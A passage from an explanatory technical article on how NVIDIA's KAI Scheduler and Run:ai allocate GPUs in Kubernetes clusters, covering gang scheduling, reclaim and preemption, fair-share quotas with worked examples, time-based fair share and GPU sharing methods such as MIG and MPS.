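On a cluster that has KAI without the rest of Run:ai, users send a pod to KAI by naming the scheduler in the pod's description and labeling the pod with one of KAI's queues, according to OpenNebula's *Deployment of NVIDIA KAI Scheduler*. In Run:ai, administrators group nodes into node pools, for instance by GPU type, and each project has its own queue in each pool. A component called the pod-grouper collects each workload's pods into a pod group so KAI can handle them as a unit.

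KAI starts each scheduling cycle by taking a snapshot of the cluster's nodes, pod groups and queues. It bases every decision in that cycle on the snapshot, which keeps the decisions consistent with one another, as NVIDIA explained in 2025. If a job finishes during the cycle, KAI accounts for it in the next one.

KAI then calculates each project's fair share, which is its guaranteed quota plus a portion of the spare GPUs. Administrators can rank departments and projects, and KAI serves the higher-ranked ones first. It meets as many requests within quota as it can before lending out spare GPUs. Among projects of equal rank, the one shortest of resources goes first.

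A workload's priority counts only within its own project, so a routine test in a high-ranked project can start before an urgent job in a lower-ranked one.

### Allocate: starting a job's pods together

The allocate action uses GPUs that are free, or soon will be because their pods are already shutting down. It never stops or moves running work. KAI does gang scheduling, so it finds a place for every required pod in the group before assigning any of them. If it can't place them all, it leaves them all Pending and tries again in the next cycle.

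Suppose eight GPUs are free and two training jobs each need eight pods with one GPU per pod. If the scheduler placed pods one at a time, the jobs could deadlock, each holding four GPUs and waiting for four more. KAI gives all eight GPUs to the first job, and the second holds none while it waits. If each job takes three hours, both are finished after six hours.

The required number of pods can be lower than the total. If both jobs could train with four workers, their users could set a minimum of four and a maximum of eight, and the jobs could run side by side on four GPUs each. KAI Scheduler (2026), the project's README, calls these elastic workloads. KAI can add or remove pods within those limits while the workloads run.

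KAI can also apply the rule to groups within a group. For an inference system with separate prefill and decode workers, it can delay the whole system until the required pods of both groups fit.

Gang scheduling works only if KAI groups the right pods together, and how it groups them depends on the type of Kubernetes object that creates them. NVIDIA's *Gang Scheduling* warns that KAI puts all the pods of a StatefulSet in one pod group but creates a separate group for each replica of a Deployment. A team that runs its eight training workers as a Deployment could therefore still end up in such a deadlock, even with KAI installed.

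Run:ai users currently have little alternative to KAI for gang scheduling. In Kubernetes 1.36, the newest release that Run:ai 2.26 supports, built-in gang scheduling is still in alpha and off by default, according to Kubernetes' *Gang Scheduling*.

### Consolidate: moving jobs to make room

A workload that does not fit stays Pending unless its request is within its project's quota or fair share. If it is, KAI tries to make room, first by moving other jobs, the least disruptive option.

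Suppose a cluster has two nodes with eight GPUs each, and each node is running a four-GPU training job. Eight GPUs are free, but a pod that needs eight doesn't fit because a pod has to run on a single node. Administrators call this fragmentation. The pod fits only if one of the training jobs moves to the other node.

KAI tests the move on an in-memory copy of the cluster before it touches any running pod. In the copy, it moves the first job from node 1 to the four free GPUs on node 2, then places the new pod on node 1. If every workload has a place, KAI carries out the plan. Otherwise, it discards the plan and tries another combination. Every job that KAI stops for consolidation must be able to restart immediately.

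The blogger smileusd, who traced this process through KAI's source code, compares it to a database transaction. The scheduler can set a checkpoint, try several simulated steps, roll back if they fail, and commit them once the whole plan works. KAI tests plans for reclaim and preempt the same way.

KAI can move only preemptible workloads, which the scheduler is allowed to stop. According to the software vendor ZenML, training jobs are preemptible by default in Run:ai, while notebooks and inference services are not. In the example, only one of the two jobs needs to be preemptible. If neither were, the new pod would have to wait.

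"Moving" a job really means stopping its pods on one node and restarting it on the other from its last checkpoint.

Bin-packing would have made the move unnecessary. Under this strategy, KAI gives priority to nodes that are already partly full, so it would have put both training jobs on node 1 and left all of node 2 free for the eight-GPU pod. Under spreading, it gives priority to emptier nodes, which leads to the fragmented layout in the example. But spreading also puts less load on each node, and a service with replicas on several nodes loses fewer of them when one node fails.

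Administrators can set the strategy separately for GPUs and CPUs. For clusters that run NVIDIA Cloud Functions, Nvidia's service for deploying GPU workloads, the company recommends bin-packing GPU work and spreading CPU work. The recommended settings also turn off consolidate and preempt, so KAI doesn't use either action to interrupt running work. According to Nvidia's scheduler documentation, a cluster without consolidation may become more fragmented and make less use of its GPUs. Bin-packing alone can't prevent this, because jobs end at different times and leave gaps.

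Fragmentation also occurs inside GPUs that several workloads share. If two 80 GB GPUs each have 40 GB free, neither can hold a model that needs 60 GB on one GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Fractions* says that the scheduler tries to consolidate this free memory too, if the workloads are preemptible.

### Reclaim and preempt: stopping other jobs

If moving jobs doesn't make enough room, KAI tries to reclaim GPUs from other projects. Suppose two teams share two eight-GPU nodes, and each team has a quota of eight GPUs. While the first team is away, the second fills both nodes with four preemptible jobs that use four GPUs each. When the first team returns and submits an eight-GPU pod, no GPUs are free, so moving jobs can't make room. KAI stops the two jobs on one node and returns them to the queue, which brings the second team back to its quota.

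KAI reclaims GPUs first from projects above their fair share, then from those above quota. It can stop only preemptible workloads, so non-preemptible ones can't borrow GPUs beyond their project's quota. High priority doesn't protect a workload from reclaim by another project. For example, a low-priority training job can take GPUs from another project's high-priority notebook if the notebook is preemptible and its project is above its fair share.

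A job that is partly within quota counts as borrowed work. If a team with a quota of five runs a single eight-GPU job, KAI can stop the entire job, even though the team borrowed only three of the GPUs.

The last way to make room is preempt, which applies within one project. If a team has filled its quota with low-priority training jobs and then submits an urgent one, KAI can stop enough of those jobs to fit it, again only if they are preemptible.

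The source code contains a fifth action after these four, stale gang eviction. smileusd explains that it clears out stuck pod groups, such as a training job that has lost some of its required pods and holds GPUs without making progress.

The scheduler writes a bind request that names the pod, the node and the GPUs, and a separate component called the binder attaches the pod to the node. The scheduler can go on with its next cycle while the binder works. If binding fails partway, the binder undoes the changes it has already made.

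### Keeping a job's GPUs close together

Two nodes with the same number of free GPUs may not be equally good for a training job, because the GPUs exchange data at every step and none can continue until the exchange is complete. The slowest link between the GPUs therefore limits the job's speed.

Suppose each step takes one second of calculation, and then every GPU has to send 14 GB. Sending the data takes 0.02 seconds over a link that carries 700 GB per second and 0.28 seconds over one that carries 50 GB per second, so each step takes about 25% longer on the slower link. Training programs can hide part of this delay by sending data while they calculate.

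The differences are large in Nvidia's newer systems, which connect all the GPUs in a rack directly. A GB300 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs into a group called an NVLink domain, using Nvidia's fast GPU connection, NVLink, as Anyscale's *Maximizing the Power of NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes. The rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, and traffic to another rack has to use a slower network.

Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* warns that a scheduler that treats the GPUs as one flat pool ignores this layout. It might split a 32-GPU job evenly between two racks, even when either rack had room for the whole job. Nvidia's management software provides two identifiers, a cluster UUID and a clique ID, that a scheduler can use to locate each GPU in the NVLink network.

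KAI uses a description of the cluster's levels, such as data center zone, rack and node. A workload can require, or only prefer, that all its pods run in the same rack. KAI first chooses a rack, or another part of the network, and then the nodes within it. According to smileusd, it favors the fullest part that still has room. If one rack has 12 free trays and another has eight, a job that needs eight trays goes to the second, which leaves the first rack's 48 free GPUs together for a bigger job.

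A strict placement requirement can lengthen the wait. If each rack has only 20 free GPUs, a 32-GPU job that requires a single rack stays Pending, however many GPUs are free in total. If the job only prefers a single rack, it can start at once across several racks, though it may run more slowly.

*Efficient job Scheduling with SLURM Block Topology on Crusoe* (Cala and Baikar, 2025) reports that placing jobs by rack raised throughput by more than 10% when training a Llama 4 Scout model on GB200 NVL72 racks. Cala and Baikar work for Crusoe, a cloud provider that rents out these systems, and they used Slurm, a different scheduler from KAI. Their result is evidence for placing jobs by rack, but it doesn't show how well KAI does this.

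The cloud provider Nebius sees less benefit from careful placement in conventional clusters. Its *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* explains that a well-built network has enough capacity at every level, so a small job spread over several switches loses no bandwidth and has only slightly longer delays. Placement matters more for jobs that span a large part of the network, especially if they exchange many small messages. An organization with a few ordinary eight-GPU servers probably has little to gain from topology settings beyond keeping small jobs on one server.

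### Lost work and long waits

Consolidate, reclaim and preempt all make room by interrupting running jobs. If an eight-GPU job saves a checkpoint every hour, an interruption at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or four GPU-hours. A job without checkpoints loses everything since it started. Consolidation can interrupt a job even when its team is within quota, because KAI checks whether the job can restart, not how much work it would lose.

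Interruptions can also be frequent. KAI recalculates fair shares in every cycle, so a job may start on borrowed GPUs in one cycle and lose them in the next. Administrators can limit this by setting a minimum runtime for a node pool, during which the scheduler may not stop a newly started job. But with a one-hour minimum, an urgent inference service may have to wait up to an hour for GPUs that its project is entitled to. Nvidia advises caution with this setting on node pools that also serve interactive or real-time work.

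Users can avoid interruptions by making their work non-preemptible, but this causes other problems. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) describes these problems at a research institute where about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs. The institute's previous scheduler, which was not KAI, had priorities and let each team protect a limited number of GPUs from preemption. Some researchers ran idle jobs to hold GPUs until they needed them. Eventually every running job had high priority, and lower-priority work got no GPU time. On-call engineers spent most of their ticket time negotiating the shutdown of protected jobs on machines that needed maintenance.

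KAI offers similar controls, so its users have similar reasons to hold on to GPUs. Priorities count only within a project, so a team that marks everything as urgent gains nothing over other teams, but it can make the setting useless for its own members. The scheduler also can't reclaim GPUs from an idle notebook that isn't preemptible, even when a colleague in the same project needs them.

Large jobs can wait a long time behind small ones. A job that needs eight GPUs on one node can start only when all eight are available, while a one-GPU job can use the first that becomes free. If small jobs keep arriving, they may take each free GPU before all eight are free at once. KAI can make room by moving or stopping the small jobs, but only if they are preemptible and the large job meets the conditions for one of the actions.

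Fair shares don't always determine which large job runs. In Nvidia's example, two projects each have a quota of five GPUs on a ten-GPU cluster. If both submit a ten-GPU job, both requests exceed their project's share, and the job that arrived first runs. In January 2026, Blockchain News reported that version 2.24 has an option to take past use into account. This helps teams whose occasional large jobs lose out to other teams' frequent small ones.

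### Running beside another scheduler

KAI often runs on the same cluster as the standard Kubernetes scheduler. OpenNebula's *Deployment of the NVIDIA KAI Scheduler*, a guide for KAI version 0.17.0, notes that workloads have to select KAI explicitly. A pod that doesn't select it goes to the standard scheduler, which ignores KAI's queues and quotas. Anyone who can create such pods on the GPU nodes can therefore take GPUs regardless of their team's share, unless an administrator prevents it.

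Shared GPUs create another conflict because the standard scheduler counts only whole GPUs. If KAI gives a notebook half of a GPU, the standard scheduler still counts that GPU as free and might assign it to another pod.

Run:ai prevents this with a reservation pod. When a user requests part of a GPU, Run:ai creates an additional pod that requests the full GPU, in a separate area of the cluster called `runai-reservation`. On a node with eight GPUs, the standard scheduler then counts seven as free. KAI tracks the unused half of the eighth GPU and can assign it to a second notebook. The reservation pod only stops other schedulers from assigning the GPU; enforcing the notebooks' memory limits requires other software.

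As a result, only workloads that go through KAI can use the remaining half. If a cluster has few of them, one small notebook can still block most of a GPU. Reservation pods also don't make the standard scheduler follow quotas. Giving each scheduler its own nodes is simpler, but then neither can use GPUs that the other leaves idle.

### Scheduling speed in large clusters

KAI has more to calculate than a scheduler that only looks for a free node. With 20 preemptible jobs, there are in principle more than a million combinations of jobs to stop or move, and KAI has to simulate a combination to check whether it works. A thorough search could take too long in a busy cluster.

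Administrators can limit how many consolidation plans KAI tests and how many jobs from each queue an action considers in a cycle. Lower limits shorten the cycle, but KAI may then miss a plan that would have made room for a waiting job.

They can also divide the cluster into shards, each with its own scheduler and settings. A shard's scheduler considers only the nodes, queues and pod groups that carry its label, so it has less to examine. One shard might pack training jobs tightly, while another spreads inference services and interrupts them less readily. A job in one shard cannot use free GPUs in another, so dividing the cluster too finely brings back some of the waste that sharing is meant to avoid.

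The KAI Scheduler README describes the software as designed for clusters with thousands of nodes and a high throughput of workloads. It also mentions workload signatures, an optimization for large submissions with many pods. But it gives no scheduling times or test results to show how KAI performs at that scale. An organization planning a cluster of that size would need to test how long a scheduling cycle takes with its own mix of jobs, particularly when the cluster is full and KAI has to search for work to move or stop.

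## How GPU capacity is divided among teams

KAI Scheduler compares the GPUs each team holds with the team's fair share to decide which jobs to start and which it may stop. Administrators set the numbers that determine that share in KAI Resource Management, which maps a cluster's GPUs to the parts of an organization. Smith describes it as a replacement for tracking GPU quotas in a spreadsheet. In Nvidia's example, a platform team guarantees half the cluster to research and prevents any single team from taking the rest.

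### Departments, projects and node pools

Users submit workloads to a project, which can represent a team, an initiative or one person. Projects can belong to departments. NVIDIA's *Adapting AI Initiatives to Your Organization* suggests, for example, that a university could make each faculty a department and each student a project, and a company could do the same with its business units and teams.

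Administrators set quotas separately for each node pool. A project might have a quota of 10 GPUs in a pool of H100 nodes and 30 in a pool of older A100 nodes. A project with a quota of zero can still borrow a pool's spare GPUs unless the administrator turns borrowing off, which shuts the project out of the pool. Each pool has its own instance of the scheduler, and a second-level scheduler chooses between pools based on the user's preferences and what is free.

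KAI itself works only with queues. According to NVIDIA, Run:ai creates one queue for each project in each node pool and one for each department in each pool, so a department with three projects and two pools has eight queues. The project queues sit below the department queues, and KAI Scheduler's *Scheduling Queues* specifies that only queues at the bottom of the hierarchy accept jobs.

For a project that has 50 guaranteed GPUs, the main part of the queue's definition could look like this:

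```yaml
spec:
  parentQueue: ai-department
  priority: 100
  resources:
    gpu:
      quota: 50
      overQuotaWeight: 3
      limit: -1
```

An organization that uses KAI without the rest of Run:ai can write such definitions by hand.

### Quota, weight, limit and rank

Each project has four main settings in each node pool:

- Quota is the number of GPUs the project is guaranteed. It can include a fraction, such as 2.3 GPUs. Non-preemptible workloads have to fit within it.
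- Over-quota weight determines how much of the spare capacity the project gets. A project with a weight of 3 gets three times as much as one with a weight of 1.
- Limit is the most the project may hold, including what it borrows.
- Rank determines which projects the scheduler serves first. Run:ai used to call it priority, and KAI's queue definitions still do.

Departments have the same settings, and both levels also have quotas for CPU cores and ordinary memory.

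Weights matter only between projects of equal rank. If one project outranks the others and has enough work waiting, it can take all the spare GPUs. A project's rank applies only within its department, so a top-ranked project in a low-ranked department can receive spare GPUs after a low-ranked project in another department.

Two defaults can surprise administrators. If over-quota weights are off, Run:ai uses the quotas as weights, so a project with a large quota also gets a large share of the spare GPUs. The limit is "Unlimited" by default in Run:ai, but KAI Scheduler's documentation gives the default as 0 (no additional resources) in one place and -1 (no limit) in another. Setting the limit explicitly is safer when using KAI alone.

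### Dividing 100 GPUs among three teams

After meeting requests within quota, the scheduler divides the remaining GPUs among projects that want more. NVIDIA gives this rule for projects of equal rank:

over-quota share = (project's weight ÷ sum of the projects' weights) × unused GPUs

fair share = quota + over-quota share

Suppose Research, Product and Platform share 100 GPUs. They have the same rank and no limits.

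| Project | Quota | Weight | Fair share when all want more | Fair share when Product is idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 50 | 3 | 62 | 80 |
| Product | 20 | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Platform | 10 | 1 | 14 | 20 |

The quotas add up to 80, which leaves 20 spare GPUs. When all three teams want more, Research gets three fifths of the spare GPUs, or 12, and the other two teams get 4 each.

When Product has nothing to run, its 20 GPUs also become spare, so there are 40 to lend. Research and Platform split them three to one, so Research gets 30 and Platform gets 10 on top of their quotas.

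When Product returns with enough work to fill its fair share, it is entitled to 24 GPUs, but none are free. KAI therefore reclaims 18 from Research and 6 from Platform, which brings them back to 62 and 14. Of Product's 24 GPUs, 20 are guaranteed and 4 are borrowed. If Product needed only its quota of 20, KAI would reclaim 15 from Research and 5 from Platform.

Platform is more likely than Research to lose borrowed GPUs first, even though Research holds more of them. KAI Scheduler's *Fairness* describes a queue's saturation ratio as the number of GPUs it holds divided by its fair share. The higher the ratio, the more likely KAI is to reclaim GPUs from that queue. When Product returns, the ratio is 80 ÷ 62, or 1.29, for Research and 20 ÷ 14, or 1.43, for Platform.

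### Checking the rule against the documentation

In Nvidia's example of this calculation, a project has a quota of 6 GPUs and half the total weight in a pool with 20 unused GPUs. Its fair share is 6 + 10 = 16 GPUs.

The formula is less clear about whether an idle project's weight still counts. If Product's weight stayed in the sum while it was idle, Research would get three fifths of the 40 spare GPUs (24), Platform would get one fifth (8), and 8 would be left over. According to KAI's documentation, the division repeats until nothing is left. The remaining 8 GPUs are divided in the same proportions, then whatever remains of those, so the totals approach 30 for Research and 10 for Platform. NVIDIA also wrote in 2025 that spare GPUs go to queues that are still "unsatisfied", which excludes Product.

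The pseudocode in KAI's documentation doesn't quite match this. It subtracts each queue's share from the remaining GPUs before it calculates the next queue's share, so the queues it handles first get more. If it handled Research first and Platform last, the three teams would get about 66, 22 and 12 GPUs instead of 62, 24 and 14. The pseudocode is probably a simplification, since the accompanying text and the Run:ai formula both describe a division by weight.

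### Where placement departs from the rule

Fair shares are targets that the scheduler often can't meet exactly, partly because a calculated share may not be a whole number of GPUs. In Nvidia's example, a project with one sixth of the total weight is due 3.33 of the 20 unused GPUs, but the documentation gives its share as 3.

Job size usually matters more. If Research runs only eight-GPU jobs, seven of them use 56 GPUs, and an eighth would bring it to 64, above its share of 62. Job size also affects reclaim. To get 18 GPUs back from Research, KAI would have to stop three eight-GPU jobs, which would free 24.

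A team may also get less than its share because of fragmentation, or because a node has free GPUs but too few free CPU cores.

A team can get more than its share if no other team requests the GPUs. Nvidia gives the example of two projects with equal weights and quotas of 5 GPUs each in a 20-GPU cluster. Each is due 10 GPUs, but if one requests only 5, the other can have 15 until the next scheduling cycle, when the division may change.

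Besides setting a minimum runtime, administrators can slow reclaim by raising KAI's `reclaimerUtilizationMultiplier`. Its default is 1.0, and a value of 1.2 makes reclaim 20% more conservative. KAI doesn't allow values below 1.0 because they could make queues reclaim from each other endlessly.

### How a team with occasional large jobs can starve

The rule described so far depends only on what each team currently holds and wants, so a team that has waited for days has no advantage over one that has just finished a long run.

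NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* illustrates the problem with an example in which two teams share 100 GPUs. A language model team has a quota of 30, and 10 of those GPUs constantly serve customers. A vision team has a quota of 20 and a steady stream of small training jobs. The teams have equal weights, so each is due 25 of the 50 spare GPUs.

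The language team submits a training job that needs 60 GPUs. It has 20 left in its quota, so it has to borrow 40, which is 15 more than its share of the spare capacity. KAI would lend it the extra GPUs if nobody else wanted them, but the vision team always has more jobs waiting. Each time GPUs become free, the vision team's small jobs take them before there are enough for the large one. The training job may therefore wait indefinitely, while the customer service keeps running on guaranteed GPUs.

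Weights alone don't prevent this. A team with three quarters of the weight can still lose out on GPUs if it submits large jobs and another team submits small ones, because each large job would push it above its fair share while the other team still appears to be below its own.

Two teams with identical shares and similar jobs can still get unequal treatment. If neither holds spare GPUs and both have jobs waiting, KAI needs a tie-breaker. Nvidia's post mentions the workload's submission time, but also the queue's age and then alphabetical order. Ranking two queues by age or name always gives the same result, so those tie-breakers would favor the same team every time.

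### How past use changes a team's share

Time-based fair share, which Nvidia added in Run:ai 2.24, takes past use into account. The scheduler compares the spare capacity each queue has used with the amount its weight entitles it to. It then lowers the effective weight of queues that have used more and raises the effective weight of those that have used less. Quotas and ranks work as before.

The division itself stays the same, with the effective weight in place of the configured one:

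over-quota share = (effective weight ÷ sum of effective weights) × unused GPUs

Nvidia's post lists the inputs to the effective weight but gives no equation for it. A simple rule that behaves as described is:

effective weight = w + k × (w − u), or 0 if the result is negative

Here *w* is the queue's fraction of the total weight, *u* is its past use as a fraction of capacity, and *k*, which Nvidia calls the K-value, sets how strongly the scheduler corrects imbalances. If *k* is 0, past use has no effect.

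In Nvidia's example, two queues should get 75% and 25% of the spare capacity but have used 90% and 10%. With *k* = 1, the rule gives them effective weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The second queue temporarily gets 40% so that its average moves back toward 25%.

NVIDIA's *Node Pools*, the reference for the settings in version 2.26, gives the parameters and their defaults:

- The K-value is 1.
- The window, the period over which the scheduler counts past use, is seven days. By default it slides, so it always covers the last seven days. It can also "tumble", which means that the count restarts at fixed times, such as every Monday morning.
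- Decay, which makes older use count for less, is off. With a half-life of 24 hours, use from a day ago would count half and use from two days ago a quarter.

The feature is off by default, and the reference labels it experimental. Administrators turn it on separately for each node pool. The scheduler needs a record of past use, which Run:ai keeps in Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system.

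### A numerical run

Suppose a vision team and a language team share 100 GPUs with equal weights and no quotas, so all the GPUs are spare capacity. Over the past week, the vision team used 80% of the capacity at a steady rate and the language team used 10%. The language team now submits a 60-GPU job, and the vision team has enough small jobs to fill whatever is left.

Without time-based fair share, each team's share is 50 GPUs, so the 60-GPU job has to wait. The table shows what happens under the simple rule above, with *k* = 1 and a sliding seven-day window, if the job starts immediately and the vision team uses the other 40 GPUs.

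| Days since the job started | Past use, language / vision | Effective weight, language / vision | Fair share, language / vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% / 80% | 0.90 / 0.20 | 82 / 18 |
| 2 | 24% / 69% | 0.76 / 0.31 | 71 / 29 |
| 4 | 39% / 57% | 0.61 / 0.43 | 59 / 41 |

The language team starts with a fair share of 82, so its job fits. As the job runs, the team's past use grows and its share shrinks. The share falls below 60 late on the fourth day. From then on, KAI may stop the job if the vision team has work waiting. The vision team's share then becomes too small again, and the language team eventually gets another turn.

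A large job may therefore run in several stretches, each resuming from the last checkpoint. This suits training jobs that save their state often. A job that must run for a week without interruption would still need enough quota to cover it.

A higher K-value gives the waiting team a larger share at the start. With *k* = 2, the vision team's effective weight would be 0.5 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.8), which is negative, so its fair share would be 0. Nvidia warns that a team's share can fall to 0 even at the default K-value of 1. For example, under the simple rule, a team with a fifth of the weight would reach 0 once it had used two fifths of the capacity.

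Time-based fair share can also penalize a team for using GPUs that nobody else wanted. Nvidia says it avoids this by measuring use against the cluster's capacity instead of other teams' use. This helps light users, since a team that ran alone on 10 of 100 GPUs counts as having used 10% rather than 100%. But in Nvidia's own scenario, the vision team borrows GPUs while the language team has no large job to run, and still loses priority when that job arrives. This is fair if an organization treats spare GPUs as a weekly budget, but not if it treats them as leftovers. A shorter window or some decay would reduce the effect of such use sooner.

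### Testing the settings in a simulator

The weights, the window and the K-value interact in ways that are hard to predict, and a bad choice can leave a team without spare GPUs for days. KAI Scheduler includes an open-source simulator that lets administrators test these settings before applying them. An administrator describes the queues, their weights and the workloads in a YAML file, and the simulator shows how many GPUs each queue would hold over time.

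Nvidia ran its scenario with the language and vision teams in the simulator, so the results show how the rule behaves with those inputs but aren't measurements from a real cluster. The simulator would be most useful to an administrator who enters the sizes and lengths of the organization's own jobs, including the rare large ones. Nvidia also suggests experimenting on a single node pool, which leaves the rest of the cluster unaffected.

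### Who decides the quotas

The scheduler divides GPUs according to quotas and weights that people have to choose, sometimes based on who paid for the GPUs. Older Run:ai documentation describes a university where the computer science and geophysics departments each bought 80 GPUs. They are willing to share as long as each can have its 80 when it needs them. If the geophysics projects together hold 100 GPUs, the scheduler treats 20 of them as borrowed.

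In a company that buys GPUs centrally, teams are more likely to negotiate their quotas. Each team has a reason to ask for a large quota, because other teams can reclaim any GPUs it uses beyond that quota. If over-quota weights are off, a larger quota also gives the team more of the spare capacity. The formula does not determine whether Research should have a quota of 50 GPUs or 30.

The way an administrator sets up projects can matter as much as the quotas. Suppose two teams have one project each, both with a weight of 1, and split the spare GPUs evenly. If the administrator gives one team three projects with the same weight, that team gets three quarters of the spare GPUs. Making each team a department prevents this, because the scheduler divides spare GPUs first among departments and then among the projects inside them.

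### GPUs held idle within quota

If Research fills its quota of 50 with idle notebooks, Product and Platform can't borrow those GPUs. Reclaim can't free them, because it takes back only what a team holds beyond its quota.

In its 2025 post on the scheduler, Nvidia argued that guaranteed quotas stop researchers from taking more GPUs than they need early in the day to be sure of having them later. Quotas do remove one motive for this, since a team can get its GPUs back when it needs them. But the quota is guaranteed to the project, so a researcher may still hold on to a GPU for fear that a colleague in the same project will take it. Researchers at Ai2 held idle GPUs even with protected allocations.

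Run:ai's idle GPU timeout stops a workload after its GPUs have been idle for a set time. An administrator can set it for a whole project. Run:ai notes that the timeout must be shorter than the maximum duration for the same type of workload, or it will never take effect. A short timeout frees more GPUs but may also close the notebook of someone who is only taking a break.

### Quotas that exceed the hardware

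An administrator can set quotas that add up to more GPUs than the cluster has, which Nvidia calls over-subscription. Suppose the Research, Product and Platform teams had quotas of 60, 40 and 20 on the same 100 GPUs. If Research and Product filled their quotas with non-preemptible work, Platform would get none of its 20.

NVIDIA advises against over-subscription, in which teams' quotas add up to more GPUs than the cluster has. It warns that the scheduler may then fail to start workloads that are within quota, or even stop non-preemptible ones. Teams rarely need all their GPUs at once, but the scheduler already lends out the unused ones, so larger quotas only add guarantees that it may be unable to meet. Administrators can turn on a setting that helps prevent over-subscription, but it is off by default.

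The same problem can arise inside a department. If the projects' quotas add up to more than the department's quota, the scheduler limits their combined non-preemptible work to the department's quota, so a project may not get GPUs that its own quota appears to guarantee.

Node failures can also leave fewer working GPUs than the quotas add up to. The original quotas of 50, 20 and 10 leave a margin of 20 GPUs, which teams can borrow while it isn't needed. If the quotas added up to 100, a single failed node would break a guarantee when every team wanted its full quota.

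## How several workloads share one GPU

KAI Scheduler can place two workloads on one GPU, but other software has to keep each within its share of the memory. Nvidia is replacing Run:ai's proprietary method for this with memory limits built into CUDA.

Workloads can share an Nvidia GPU in three general ways: time-slicing, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) and Multi-Process Service (MPS). The latest version of MPS includes the new memory limits.

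### Time-slicing

With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole GPU. The GPU runs one program for a short period, saves its state and switches to the next. Each program's data stays in GPU memory between turns, so two programs that need 50 GB each don't fit on an 80 GB GPU.

Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* explains that Nvidia GPUs since the Pascal generation can interrupt a program at any instruction, so every program gets a fair turn. Each program has its own address space and cannot read another's data, and an error in one does not stop the others. The performance isolation that Google Cloud lists as a benefit means only that the turns are fair. A program that had the GPU to itself loses about half its speed when a second busy program arrives.

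Administrators often set up time-slicing by configuring Nvidia's device plugin to advertise one GPU as several. If the plugin advertises four, Kubernetes places up to four pods on the GPU, but nothing limits each pod to a quarter of the memory. If the first pod takes 70 GB, the others may crash.

### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG divides a GPU's hardware into partitions, each with its own compute cores, memory and cache, according to Microsoft, which recommends MIG for production workloads. A busy or crashing program in one partition has little effect on the others. MIG is available only on some Nvidia GPUs, including the A100, H100 and H200. An 80 GB H100 can have up to seven partitions, the smallest with 10 GB.

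The drawback is that partitions come in fixed sizes. A program that needs 12 GB has to take a 20 GB partition and leave 8 GB unused. If the program later needs 25 GB, an administrator has to stop it and give it a larger partition. Administrators can create new partitions in unused parts of the GPU while other programs run, but they cannot resize a partition that is in use.

Kubernetes can take over some of this work through Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA). *A day in the life of an NVIDIA H100 on Red Hat* (Patil, 2026) covers MIG partitioning through DRA in OpenShift 5.

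### Multi-Process Service

MPS lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. Each program is a client of an MPS server, which passes the clients' work to the GPU together. This helps when no single program can fully use the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do its calculations.

For example, two programs might each have 10 seconds of work that occupies only half of the SMs. If they take turns, they need 20 seconds. Under MPS they can run side by side and finish in little more than 10 seconds, as long as they don't slow each other down in other ways. MPS also wastes less time switching between programs. Panchal's *One GPU, Many Models* rates this overhead as high for time-slicing, low for MPS and zero for MIG.

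An administrator can cap the share of the GPU's threads that each client may use. With four clients, a cap of 25% mostly prevents them from interfering with each other, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* suggests that 50% usually works better, because a client can then use what the others leave idle. The cap does not reserve capacity, so a client with a 50% cap may get much less than half of the GPU when the others are busy.

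| Method | What it divides | What it isolates | What can change while workloads run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Time | Address spaces and errors | Programs can join and leave |
| MIG | Compute, memory and cache | Address spaces, errors and performance | New partitions can use free parts of the GPU, but occupied ones keep their size |
| MPS | Compute and memory, if an administrator sets limits | Address spaces, but not fatal GPU faults | Programs can join and leave, and CUDA 13.4 lets administrators set memory limits on running containers |

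### Run:ai's earlier GPU fractions

In Run:ai's earlier method, a user requests either a fraction of a GPU, such as 0.5, or an amount of memory, such as 40 GB. The scheduler finds a GPU with enough unassigned memory, and Run:ai's software on the node keeps the workload within its request. NVIDIA contrasts this with MIG, where an administrator has to configure every partition. Fractions can be any size, and Run:ai can create and release them while other workloads run.

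A portion refers only to memory, so the amount depends on the GPU. Half of an A100 is 20 GB on the 40 GB version and 40 GB on the 80 GB version. Users who know how much memory their model needs should therefore request that amount instead of a portion.

By default, a workload's share of GPU memory doesn't limit its share of compute time. Workloads on the same GPU take turns through Nvidia's time-slicing, so a notebook with a tenth of the memory can use far more than a tenth of the GPU's time. Run:ai also has its own time-slicing feature, which divides compute time more flexibly.

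A workload can use the same fraction of several GPUs on one node. A researcher developing a model on eight 80 GB GPUs might need 40 GB on each, leaving the other 40 GB for colleagues. Version 2.26 lets administrators choose how to place fractional workloads within a node. They can pack work onto as few nodes as possible but spread it over the GPUs inside each node, so that the pods of one training job don't compete for the same GPU.

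### Dynamic fractions and memory swap

A fixed fraction wastes memory if a workload needs its full amount only occasionally. NVIDIA's *Dynamic GPU Fractions* describes an alternative in which each workload has a guaranteed request and a higher limit. On an 80 GB GPU, a workload with a request of 0.25 and a limit of 0.80 is guaranteed 20 GB and can use up to 64 GB while no other workload needs the memory.

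If another workload needs its guaranteed memory back, a component called GPUOOMKiller ends the process that borrowed it. It can do this even to a workload that the scheduler is not allowed to preempt. Nvidia recommends dynamic fractions for notebooks because a notebook's pod keeps running when its GPU process ends. The researcher loses whatever that process held in memory but can start again in the same pod.

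Memory swap handles a similar shortage without ending any workload. Suppose two chatbots need 50 GB each on an 80 GB GPU, and people rarely use both at once. Run:ai can move the idle chatbot's data to the machine's main memory and bring it back when a request arrives. At 50 GB per second, moving 50 GB takes a second in each direction. That delay is acceptable occasionally, but not if both chatbots are busy.

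### HAMi-core

When Nvidia published KAI Scheduler in April 2025, it did not release the source code for the software that enforces each workload's share of a GPU. KAI could assign two workloads 40 GB each on an 80 GB GPU, but it couldn't stop one of them from taking 60 GB. HAMi, an open-source project for sharing GPUs and other AI chips, calls this "cooperative" sharing. It is usually good enough for a team's test cluster, but one faulty program can crash others on the same GPU.

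HAMi's developers proposed a remedy the same month, and Nvidia merged it into KAI in May and June 2026. It uses HAMi-core, a library that intercepts a program's calls to CUDA:

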